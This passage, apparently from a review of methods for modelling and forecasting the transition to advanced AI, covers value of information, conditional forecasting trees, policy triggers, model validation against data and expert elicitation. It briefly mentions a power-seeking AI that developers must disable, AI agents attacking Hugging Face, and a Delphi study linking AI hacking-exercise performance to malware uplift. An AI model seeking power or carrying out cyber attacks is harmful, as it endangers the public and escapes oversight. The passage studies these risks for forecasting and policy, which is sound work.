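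The second test is stricter, because a strategy can block one threat without leading to a safe outcome. A theory of victory should be plausible, specify what people should do and keep reducing the risk. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. If that yearly chance fell by a twentieth each year, the total would be about 18 per cent.

Threat models are hard to apply because many AI disasters that would not be existential could still raise or lower existential risk. For example, widespread misinformation might weaken a society's ability to respond to later dangers, while a serious accident might frighten governments into acting. Researchers have also written far less about theories of victory than about threats. The proposal explains how to test strategies but does not rank any, so its usefulness is still unproven.

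### What is it worth to find out?

Before choosing whether to prepare or wait, the government could pay for research into how fast automation will happen. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when people can learn something before they decide.

At a 30 per cent chance of fast automation, the government prepares and pays 10. With a perfect forecast, it would prepare only when fast automation was coming, for an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7, the most the government should pay for any study.

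Real studies are less reliable. Suppose one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever future is coming. After a warning, the chance of fast automation rises to 63 per cent, so the government prepares. After a reassuring result, it falls to about 10 per cent, so the government waits. The expected cost is 6.8, so the study is worth 3.2.

A study that is right 60 per cent of the time has no value for this decision, because the government would prepare whatever the study found. Even a reassuring result would lower the chance only to 22 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent at which preparing is worthwhile.

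A modeller can use the same reasoning to decide which parameters to measure. Sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that change a model's results, but only some of those inputs also change a decision. For example, the FLOP gap in GATE can shift the surge in growth by a year. A better estimate of it would be valuable to an investor whose plans depend on the timing, but not to a government that would adopt the same policy either way.

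### Which events would change people's minds about AI risk?

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would be most informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that links a distant outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

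The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked which events would greatly change that estimate, counting only events with at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of the risk if it did or did not happen.

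The score combines the size of a revision with its probability. A simplified version takes the average revision. Suppose someone puts the extinction risk at 1 per cent. An event with a 10 per cent chance of happening would raise that estimate to 5.5 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 0.5 per cent, so the average revision is 0.9 percentage points. A second event has only a one-in-1,000 chance but would raise the estimate to 50 per cent, so the average revision is about 0.1 points. Asking whether the first event will happen is therefore more informative, even though the second would be far more shocking.

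The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, which is the value of being told outright whether the extinction will happen:

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services? | Interviews | 3.55% |
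| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Do extinction-level pathogens become feasible? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Does an effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. From the answer to even the best question, a person would learn only about 6 per cent of what they would learn from the answer to the question under debate, so no single event on the list would settle the argument.

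Both the experts and the superforecasters learned a lot from questions about concrete harm, but the experts seemed to put more weight on whether developers had managed to align advanced AI.

This is promising evidence that interviews produce better questions, but it comes from eight people who were fairly sceptical about AI risk and had to give some answers very quickly. The comparison is also biased towards the interviews, because forecasting websites do not choose their questions to be informative about extinction. Some of the questions resolve in 2030, and until then nobody can check whether the forecasters revise their views as they said they would.

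McCaslin and colleagues measure changes in belief, not improvements in decisions. A forecaster's belief could shift a lot without changing what a government should do, as with the study that was right 60 per cent of the time. A less informative event may also be more useful to a planner if it comes earlier. Large-scale deaths would persuade many people that AI is dangerous, but too late to save those who died.

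Conditional questions can also help people find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concerns 22 forecasters and experts with conflicting views of the danger. By asking both sides about the same outcome, researchers can see which earlier events matter to each. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people put their own probabilities into someone else's set of questions. Two people who do this with the same set can tell whether they disagree about the model's structure or only about the probabilities.

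Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public. Forecasters estimate the risk both if an indicator event happens and if it does not, which makes contradictions easy to spot. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance, and puts the risk at 5 per cent with it and 1 per cent without it, their overall risk has to be 1.8 per cent. An overall risk of 4 per cent would be inconsistent with their other estimates.

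### Triggers for action

A government that decides to wait needs to know when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend specifying observable events that would make officials review their plans. Their examples include an AI system that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for a review of any policy that assumes powerful AI is far off.

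In the automation example, the government should prepare once the chance of fast automation exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose the chance is now 10 per cent. Observing an event that is twice as likely if fast automation is coming as if it is not would raise the chance to 18 per cent, just below the threshold. An event that is four times as likely would raise it to 31 per cent. To set a trigger, a modeller has to estimate how much more likely the event is in one future than in the other.

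The trigger must also leave time to respond. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do six weeks of work alone, that the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, and that a new safeguard takes a year to introduce. That length would double three times in the year, so the government has to start introducing the safeguard when AI can do an eighth of six weeks' work, or slightly less than four working days.

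Economic policy has the same difficulty. Governments can wait for job losses before they pay out more support, but they need years to pass the laws and build the retraining programmes that deliver it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to put these laws and programmes in place in advance.

They list five kinds of evidence to watch, and link the first four to a disagreement about AI:

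| Evidence | What it could help settle |
|---|---|
| Performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems | Whether current methods are sufficient |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Whether progress could suddenly accelerate |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly AI changes the economy |
| Cost of training runs and the resulting gains | Whether larger systems keep getting better |
| Performance on security-related tasks | Whether AI knowledge has become a practical threat |

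Sarma and colleagues call for triggers but advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular policy. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute their importance when a system crosses them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

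These are good reasons not to write a detailed response into law years ahead. But officials can easily ignore a trigger that leads only to a discussion. A government could instead commit to holding a review within a fixed time and publishing its reasons if it does nothing. Companies face the same temptation to ignore a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations was very uncertain whether a developer would stop if it crossed one of its own safety thresholds without the required safeguards.

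Reviews also have to be frequent. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI models had limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own, but that July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### A call for better models

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* called for capability-to-outcome models specifically for cyber attacks. Gekker and colleagues report that this work ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness among the measures their experts assessed, but was not in the top ten for importance. Fourteen workshop participants scored the measures, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

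The paper uses the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack to explain why a technical score is not enough. A leaked hacking tool caused global disruption partly because of North Korea's aims, the computer systems of Britain's National Health Service and the growth of Bitcoin. Common scores for software vulnerabilities measure how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, but not these conditions.

Gekker and colleagues divide the work into three phases:

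1. Researchers collect evidence about past attacks in a consistent form, including the attackers' tools and aims, the defences and the results. They also identify which missing abilities currently hold attackers back.
2. They build models of the path from a capability to an outcome, test which assumptions matter most and look for early warning signs.
3. Officials use the models to decide which AI abilities to test first and where to set policy thresholds.

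The models should represent states, criminals and terrorists separately, because each values the same tool differently. They should also represent how attackers and defenders adapt to one another. Even for cyber attacks, Gekker and colleagues think it is infeasible to predict social effects accurately, and they hope only for better reasoning.

### Has a model changed a decision?

There is little public evidence that any AI transition model has changed a decision. Gekker and colleagues are still asking for models to inform cyber policy. Sarma and colleagues report that no model with validated parameters connects technical capability to the transformation of society, and that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts.

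Governments use some of these methods. The Centre for Future Generations cites Norway's security planning and the British government's AI scenarios for 2030 as earlier applications of morphological analysis. These examples show that officials find the method worth using, but not that it changed their decisions. Expert reviewers' comments on the Centre's own scenarios likewise changed the stories rather than any policy.

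The clearest example Sarma and colleagues give of a forecast guiding decisions is Moore's law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in chips. The chip industry then used it as a baseline for its technology plans, and companies invested to avoid falling behind it. The forecast was a simple trend without any causal links to society, so it is weak support for building complicated models. Its accuracy is also harder to interpret because companies worked to make it come true.

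Some of these models' influence may be invisible, since governments and companies rarely publish the advice that changed their minds. A ministry could test for it by recording which policy its officials prefer, and why, before and after they see a model's results. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether a model changed a decision or officials cited it to defend a choice they had already made.

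## How can a transition model be checked against evidence?

System dynamics, the method behind the stocks and flows in the small map, has a long tradition of testing models. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge (1980), in *Tests for Building Confidence in System Dynamics Models*, describe more than a dozen tests and argue that no single one is enough, so confidence in a model grows gradually as it passes more of them. Yaman Barlas (1996), in *Formal Aspects of Model Validity and Validation in System Dynamics*, advises checking a model's structure before comparing its results with data, because a model with a faulty structure can still produce the right numbers.

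Five tests are useful for transition models, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- Links: is there evidence for each arrow or equation, apart from the model's own results?
- Extreme values: does the model still behave sensibly when an input is zero or enormous?
- Fitting: can the modeller set the parameters from data and not from guesses?
- The past: does the model reproduce events that have already happened?
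- Prediction: does it correctly predict data that the modeller did not use to build it?

### Testing one link

Many accounts of AI assume that faster programming leads to more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) tested this link. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise to match, so users may have valued the extra releases less than earlier ones.

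A model in which releases rise in proportion to coding fails this test, but one in which neglected tasks hold back output does better. Suppose each release needs coding and other work, such as design and testing, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If coding is a share w of the work and rises to 2.8 times its old level while the rest stays the same, releases are multiplied by:

1 / (w / 2.8 + 1 − w)

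This equals 1.3 when coding is 36 per cent of the work. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the share would be 32 per cent. Both shares are believable, so we cannot tell from the finding which elasticity is right. The 180 per cent is also the largest effect Demirer and colleagues found, so comparing it with the 30 per cent may exaggerate the gap.

The start of the link is hard to measure too. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and programmers now have much better ones, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to measure finished work rather than rely on surveys of users.

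### Extreme values

The small map fails the second test. Its equation for the share of tasks AI can do is 0.2 × log₁₀(C / 10), where C is compute and starts at 10 units. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, C would fall to 1 and the share would be −20 per cent. Output would fall from 100 to 80, even though AI was doing no work before the war. Setting a minimum of zero for the share fixes this. The map also has no depreciation, so if firms stopped buying chips, AI would keep all its abilities for ever.

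Epoch AI's GATE model keeps technology outside AI constant, although AI might well speed up research in every field. Including that effect could make growth hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 3 per cent a year, output becomes infinite after about 33 years. GATE's planner cannot compare plans that lead to infinite consumption, so the model would need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

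GATE also gives odd results when software improves very quickly. Potlogea and Ho report that software efficiency in the model can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent. Some AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion to begin inside a few companies, with little effect on output at first. GATE cannot represent this scenario, so it cannot be used to test whether they are right.

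Modellers should also check that a model of AI has some plausible settings under which little happens. Benzell could not find any in the GATE model.

### Fitting a model to data

To fit a model, a modeller adjusts its parameters until the results match observations. A close match can be misleading if an error in one parameter makes up for an error in another. Suppose the small map is correct, so that firms invest 10 per cent of output and each tenfold rise in compute opens 20 per cent of tasks to AI. A modeller who wrongly believes that firms invest 20 per cent can still match the first year's output by assuming that each tenfold rise opens only 12.6 per cent of tasks:

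| | Correct parameters | Wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Output after one year | 106 | 106 |
| Compute after one year | 20 | 30 |
| Output after ten years | 122 | 117 |

In the first year, the mistake can be seen in compute but not in output. Data is therefore worth collecting on a model's intermediate variables as well as its outcomes.

Epoch AI took most of GATE's default values from separate studies and expert opinion. It fitted the starting speeds of hardware and software progress to recent trends, and it encourages other researchers to adjust the parameters until the model also matches current spending on compute. This would make GATE more realistic, but a match with the spending data would no longer be evidence that the model is right, because those data would have been used to set its parameters.

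### The record of *The Limits to Growth*

World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows, Randers and Behrens, 1972), has a longer record than any AI transition model. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it to link population, industrial output, food, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, the economy grows into the early twenty-first century and then collapses as resources become scarce. None of the book's main scenarios showed a collapse before 2000, though critics have often claimed that the book predicted one.

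Graham Turner (2008) compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with four scenarios and newer data. The two that fitted best were a scenario that assumes twice as many resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one that assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. A scenario in which humanity deliberately stabilises its population and output fitted worst.

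This is a respectable record for a model from 1972, but it is weak evidence about whether a collapse is coming. Most of the scenarios show similar growth until about 2020, before the feedback loops that cause the collapse have had much effect. Someone who simply extended the trends of 1970 would also have matched much of the data. In 1973 critics at the University of Sussex argued that steady improvements in technology could prevent a collapse, and we can't tell from decades of growth whether they were right.

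AI transition models have little history to reproduce. World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year in recent decades, but a model without AI can reproduce that growth too. Forrester and Senge suggest applying a model's general structure to other systems of the same kind. For example, a modeller could replace AI with electricity and check whether the model reproduces the delay of two to four decades before American factories became more productive. Barlas would judge the result by its pattern, such as the length of the delay and the shape of the rise, rather than by how closely it matched each year.

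### Why a good fit is not proof

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, that is, show that it is true. Their paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, contrasts closed systems with open ones. A proof in algebra is closed because the mathematician knows everything that goes into it. The water under a valley is an open system because geologists can drill only a limited number of holes and must make assumptions about the rock in between.

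Because of these assumptions, a model can match the data and still be wrong. The small map gives an output of 106 after a year, but so do the wrong parameters in the table, so observing 106 would not prove that the map is right. A model with the right structure can also fail to match the data because an assumed input is wrong.

Oreskes and colleagues think that data can confirm a model, in the sense of giving it some support. This support grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons but is always partial. They think models are most useful for challenging existing ideas, exploring "what if" questions and showing where more data are needed.

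Transition models are harder to check than engineering models, even if no scientific model may be strictly verifiable. Engineers can rely on their models of bridges because they have compared them with thousands of bridges, while there may be only one transition to advanced AI. An economy is also an even more open system than an aquifer, because elections, wars and inventions affect it from outside any model.

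### Are the inputs arbitrary?

The economist Robert Pindyck is harsher about the climate models on which GATE's design is based. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he calls them close to useless for analysing policy, because modellers choose some of the most important inputs more or less arbitrarily.

One such input is the discount rate. Climate damage of $1 trillion 100 years from now is worth about $250 billion today at a rate of 1.4 per cent a year, but only about $20 billion at 4 per cent. Respected economists have defended rates in this range. Data alone cannot settle the choice, because it depends partly on how much people ought to care about future generations.

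Another is the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. Martin Weitzman (2012) compared two:

- Standard: loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)²)
- Steeper: loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T / 6.081)^6.754 + (T / 20.46)²)

Here T is warming in degrees Celsius. At 2.5 degrees the losses are 1.5 and 1.7 per cent of output, a difference too small to detect. At 6 degrees they are 8 and 50 per cent. The case for expensive climate policy depends heavily on the chance of extreme warming, where nobody has data.

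Defenders of the models accept part of this criticism. John Weyant (2017) argues that the models are mainly useful for comparing policies and understanding how the parts of the problem fit together, not for producing exact numbers. Other researchers have tried to improve the inputs, for example by estimating damage from records of harvests, deaths and energy use. A government that sets a carbon tax without a model still has to make an assumption about future damage, and nobody can then examine it. Pindyck replies that elaborate equations make guesses look like knowledge.

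The defence works better for comparisons between policies than for single figures such as the ideal carbon tax. The same is true of GATE. Its automation curve has the same role as the damage function, and its estimate of the compute needed for full automation comes from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Epoch AI calls many of the model's inputs highly uncertain and suggests varying them, but acknowledges that this cannot correct mistakes in the model's structure.

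### Comparing GATE with events

GATE's default investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24 per cent of world output. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies made $410 billion of capital investments in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because some of that money paid for things such as warehouses, and because other companies also invest in AI. Even so, GATE's figure is about 60 times as large. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, the rate they planned for 2026, it would not reach $25 trillion until about 2032.

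The default growth rate of 23 per cent is for 2027, so it cannot be checked yet. To reach that rate, the world economy would have to grow more than seven times as fast as it has recently.

It is less clear whether the investment gap refutes GATE, because the model assumes both that AI and the economy work as its equations describe and that investors behave like a planner who knows the future and receives all the benefits. The gap shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Potlogea and Ho treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but a critic could just as easily conclude that AI is less profitable than GATE assumes. If modellers explain every gap as a mistake by investors, no level of investment could count against the model.

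A better test would replace the planner's investment choices with the money that companies really spent in 2025 and 2026, so that the result would not depend on whether investors were rational. The modeller would then compare the model's predictions with real figures for the world's stock of compute, the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks that AI can do and, finally, output. If the predicted stock of compute were right but the predicted output were too high, the error would be in a step between the two.

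Epoch AI also suggests replacing the planner with competing firms, so that the model would predict wages and interest rates. Interest rates could provide an early test because they depend on what people expect. In models like GATE, the real interest rate is:

r = β + η × g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, β is the planner's impatience, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With the defaults of 5 per cent for β and 1.45 for η, growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 7.9 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent gives 34 per cent. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a high return.

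Real rates on the bonds of rich countries are at most a few per cent, which suggests that most investors do not expect explosive growth soon, though they may be wrong. These low rates also make GATE's default values questionable, because the defaults imply a rate of 7.9 per cent before AI has any effect. That is much too high for safe bonds and closer to the long-run return on shares, so a modeller would first have to decide which interest rate the formula describes.

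### Grading *AI 2027*

Predictions are easier to test when forecasters publish them in advance with dates and numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives both for a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes far more capable than people during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario places two years ahead would take just over three years.

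| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date by which the leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October (OpenAI) |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The prediction for the programming score was the most clearly wrong. The score started at 72 per cent and rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters expected too little progress over an 18-month period.

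The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. But seven of them were about compute, so AI Futures Project first grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. This seems reasonable, because otherwise nearly half of the grade would measure a single driver.

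Two of the grades also depend on what counts as the prediction. METR measures the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress on this measure was at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph that accompanied the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace that the underlying model would have predicted.

The other case is the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. When METR's trial found that programmers were slower with AI tools, the forecasters decided they had set the starting level for early 2025 too high. By their revised estimate, AI was helping about as much at the end of the year as they had originally thought it was at the beginning. AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade too harsh, because much of the error was in the starting level rather than the rate of progress.

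Exact public predictions deserve credit, since most scenarios contain nothing that anyone could grade. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, judging most of the qualitative ones to be on pace while admitting that some were easy. One easy prediction was that developers would train AI with a written list of rules, which they were already doing when the scenario was published.

Slower progress than in the scenario is also unsurprising. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not take longer than in their scenario. More importantly, the events of 2025 could not test the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research once it can do all the programming. As with World3, the early data test only the growth that comes before the dramatic change.

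### When several models fit the same data

A model has an identification problem when different versions of it fit all the available data equally well. GATE's uncertainty add-on has this problem. Epoch AI calls the add-on's rival automation curves "observationally equivalent" until they separate, so before then no number of observations can help the planner tell which curve is correct.

Once the curves separate, the planner in GATE learns at once, because it observes the automated share of tasks without error. Real evidence would be much less clear. Suppose one curve levels off at 30 per cent, another has reached 40 per cent, and both are equally likely beforehand. A survey then finds that AI can do 40 per cent of tasks:

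| Typical error of the survey | Chance that the higher curve is correct |
|---|---|
| None (as in GATE) | 100% |
| 5 percentage points | 88% |
| 10 percentage points | 62% |

Nobody has measured the automated share of tasks even to within ten points, so investors could remain unsure long after the curves had separated.

The same problem affects forecasts based on METR's measurements. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and the first doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, AI will reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a year of work, in 44 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it will get there in about 27 months. But after three doublings the two paths are just over a month apart (12 months and 10.8), a gap that measurement error could easily hide. On the faster path, the doublings shorten so quickly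 that AI could do tasks of any length after 40 months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that people strongly disagree about which kind of path to expect, and that this disagreement can lead to very different predictions. Their model forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They say nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach that point, or whether any finite length would be enough.

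Updating the forecast still requires judgement, even with new data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from METR's newer measurements, which led him to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 to four months. He also cut the task length he thinks AI needs from three years to one. He based that cut on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on fitting the model, and at four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

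Other kinds of evidence can help more than further points on the same curve. Lifland and colleagues now also estimate the milestone from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. For the speed-up, they track how long the gain takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and later twice as fast, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1. Their dates changed only slightly, and they became somewhat more confident. The added confidence is reasonable, but the new methods also extend past trends, so all the methods could fail together if progress slowed.

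Poor measurements can make identification harder. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models score in the high 80s. A curve fitted to these scores would level off, but this may be because the test has no room left to show improvement, since human experts score only around 90 per cent. Models may also have memorised some answers. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions in training.

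### Why validated models are missing

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks models that use validated parameters to link technical capability to the transformation of society. They consider it difficult to model even the first step, from how well AI writes code to how productive programmers are.

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers then corrected. The drafts sometimes contained invented references or overstated what a source claimed, so the researchers checked every citation. This check is better at catching false references than at finding missing ones. The review was not systematic, and showing that something does not exist takes a thorough search. The conclusion holds for GATE, at least, because Epoch AI lists fitting the model to real data as future work.

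Nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results of influential transition models, find errors in their code or test different assumptions. Sarma and colleagues blame the small size of the field, where one team or even one person usually builds each of these models. Climate science, by comparison, has had large groups of experts and competing models for decades.

A small field also makes agreement between models less informative. GATE takes its compute requirement from Cotra's 2020 report and its FLOP gap from Davidson's. If all three predicted full automation at about the same time, the agreement would partly reflect the guesses they share.

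Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to rebuild the main models, and other teams to develop rivals with different structures. They also call for "red teams", groups that look for the conditions under which a forecast fails, and for a public comparison of every model's assumptions. The comparison would take the least work and would show which apparent agreements between models came from shared inputs.

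### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their main example is Moore's law, which chip companies planned around.

When companies act on forecasts, almost any forecast can look accurate. In an invented example, suppose companies would build ten new data centres if nobody published a forecast, and eight more for every ten that a trusted forecaster predicts. A forecaster who predicts 50 is exactly right, because companies build 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. One who predicts 20 is nearly right, because they build 26. Both would have good records even if neither understood the demand for AI.

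Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40 per cent if nobody warns of it, and governments respond to each percentage point of published risk with precautions that lower the real risk by half a point. If a modeller publishes 40 per cent, the real risk falls to 20. The forecast is then double the real risk, even though the model was correct about the risk without a warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal for *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, but they also hoped it would help people steer towards a better future. If it does, its later predictions will probably be wrong.

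Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster knows how people will react to it. In this example, the correct figure to publish is about 27 per cent, because 40 − 0.5 × 26.7 ≈ 26.7. But the modeller then needs a model of how governments respond to forecasts, which is at least as hard to test as the original model of accidents.

A more practical solution is to publish two forecasts, one assuming that a government passes a particular law and one assuming that it does not. This also allows a test that Forrester and Senge recommend, checking whether a model correctly predicts how a system changes after a new policy. The predicted effect of the law is the difference between the two forecasts, but only one of them can ever be checked. To estimate the actual effect from data, researchers would need to compare several similar places,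 only some of which passed the law. This could work for rules on how hospitals or schools use AI, but not for a worldwide limit on training.

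## How far can expert judgement fill the gaps?

Modellers turn to experts when data are missing. Experts may choose a model's structure, supply its parameters or review its results. Members of the MTAIR team decided which claims to connect, the reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned their own probabilities to his premises, and outside readers persuaded the Centre for Future Generations to add a second ending to its arms race scenario.

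Expert judgement about a model's structure is the hardest kind to check. An expert who is asked how strong one link is may never mention that a more important link is missing. Methods for judgements about parameters are better developed, because someone might eventually measure a parameter's value.

### Asking experts well

Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The usual one is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A sound version has six steps:

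1. The modeller defines the quantity so exactly that two people would later agree on the answer. "Will AI cause unemployment?" fails this test. "What share of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have a job in December 2030?" passes it.
2. The modeller recruits experts with different backgrounds and gives them all the same evidence.
3. Each expert answers alone, in writing and with reasons. For a quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who does this well will find the true answer between the low and high values nine times in ten.
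4. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, with the main reasons for high and low ones.
5. The experts revise their answers alone. The facilitator repeats the fourth step until the answers stop moving much.
6. The modeller combines the final answers, checks them for contradictions and keeps a record of the reasons.

Experts answer alone first so that the most senior person does not sway the others. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds.

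*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant for cyber attacks, in which experts first make estimates alone and then discuss them together. The same group works through every parameter, since estimating one often helps with the next. To connect these parameters to AI, the modellers need to link test results to risk. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a study that did this. Experts looked at a hacking exercise, assumed it was the hardest that an AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that an attacker with the model's help would succeed in developing malware. They were told to assume that the chance without AI was 25 per cent. The study used five exercises of increasing difficulty, which gave five points on a curve relating the difficulty of the hardest exercise a model can solve to the attacker's chance of success.

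Eliciting expert judgement is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 study of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years to estimate hundreds of parameters. AMTAIR's network for Carlsmith's argument alone needs more than 100 probabilities, and if a panel took years to estimate them, the AI systems it considered would be out of use by the time it finished.

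### Weighting experts by their accuracy

A simple average gives every expert equal weight, however reliable they are. In *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke (1991) proposed weighting experts by how they perform on test questions whose answers are known to the modeller but not to them.

Suppose two experts each give low, middle and high values for 20 test questions. The table counts how often the true answer fell into each band:

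| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Expert B is overconfident, because eight answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. Cooke measures the distance from perfect calibration with:

D = 2 × Σ n × ln(n / e)

Here n is the actual count in a band and e is the count under perfect calibration. D is 0.22 for A and 12.4 for B. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A standard chi-squared table, with three degrees of freedom, gives 0.97 for A and 0.006 for B.

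An expert can score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. If A's information score is 1 and B's is 2, the products are 0.97 and 0.012, so A gets about 99 per cent of the weight. Cooke also allows a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight.

Now the modeller asks A and B what share of office work AI will do in 2035. A's answer implies a 10 per cent chance that the share will be more than half, and B's implies a 60 per cent chance. Weighting the two equally would give 35 per cent, while Cooke's weights give about 11 per cent.

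The result depends on having enough test questions. If B had answered only ten and missed four, B's calibration score would have been 0.10. With A's score unchanged, B's weight would then have risen from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. In studies outside AI, Cooke's weights have usually done better than equal weights on questions that the modeller held back when setting the weights.

Good questions for testing experts' judgement about AI are scarce. A flood modeller can use old river measurements that the experts have never seen, but AI experts already know most published test scores. AI companies have many other figures that would work, but mostly keep them private. The larger difficulty is that test questions should require the same skill as the real questions, and nobody has yet seen an economy absorb AI that can do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts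 among the field's main weaknesses. The next best option is to ask experts for forecasts about the near future and check them against what happens.

### The tournament of 2022

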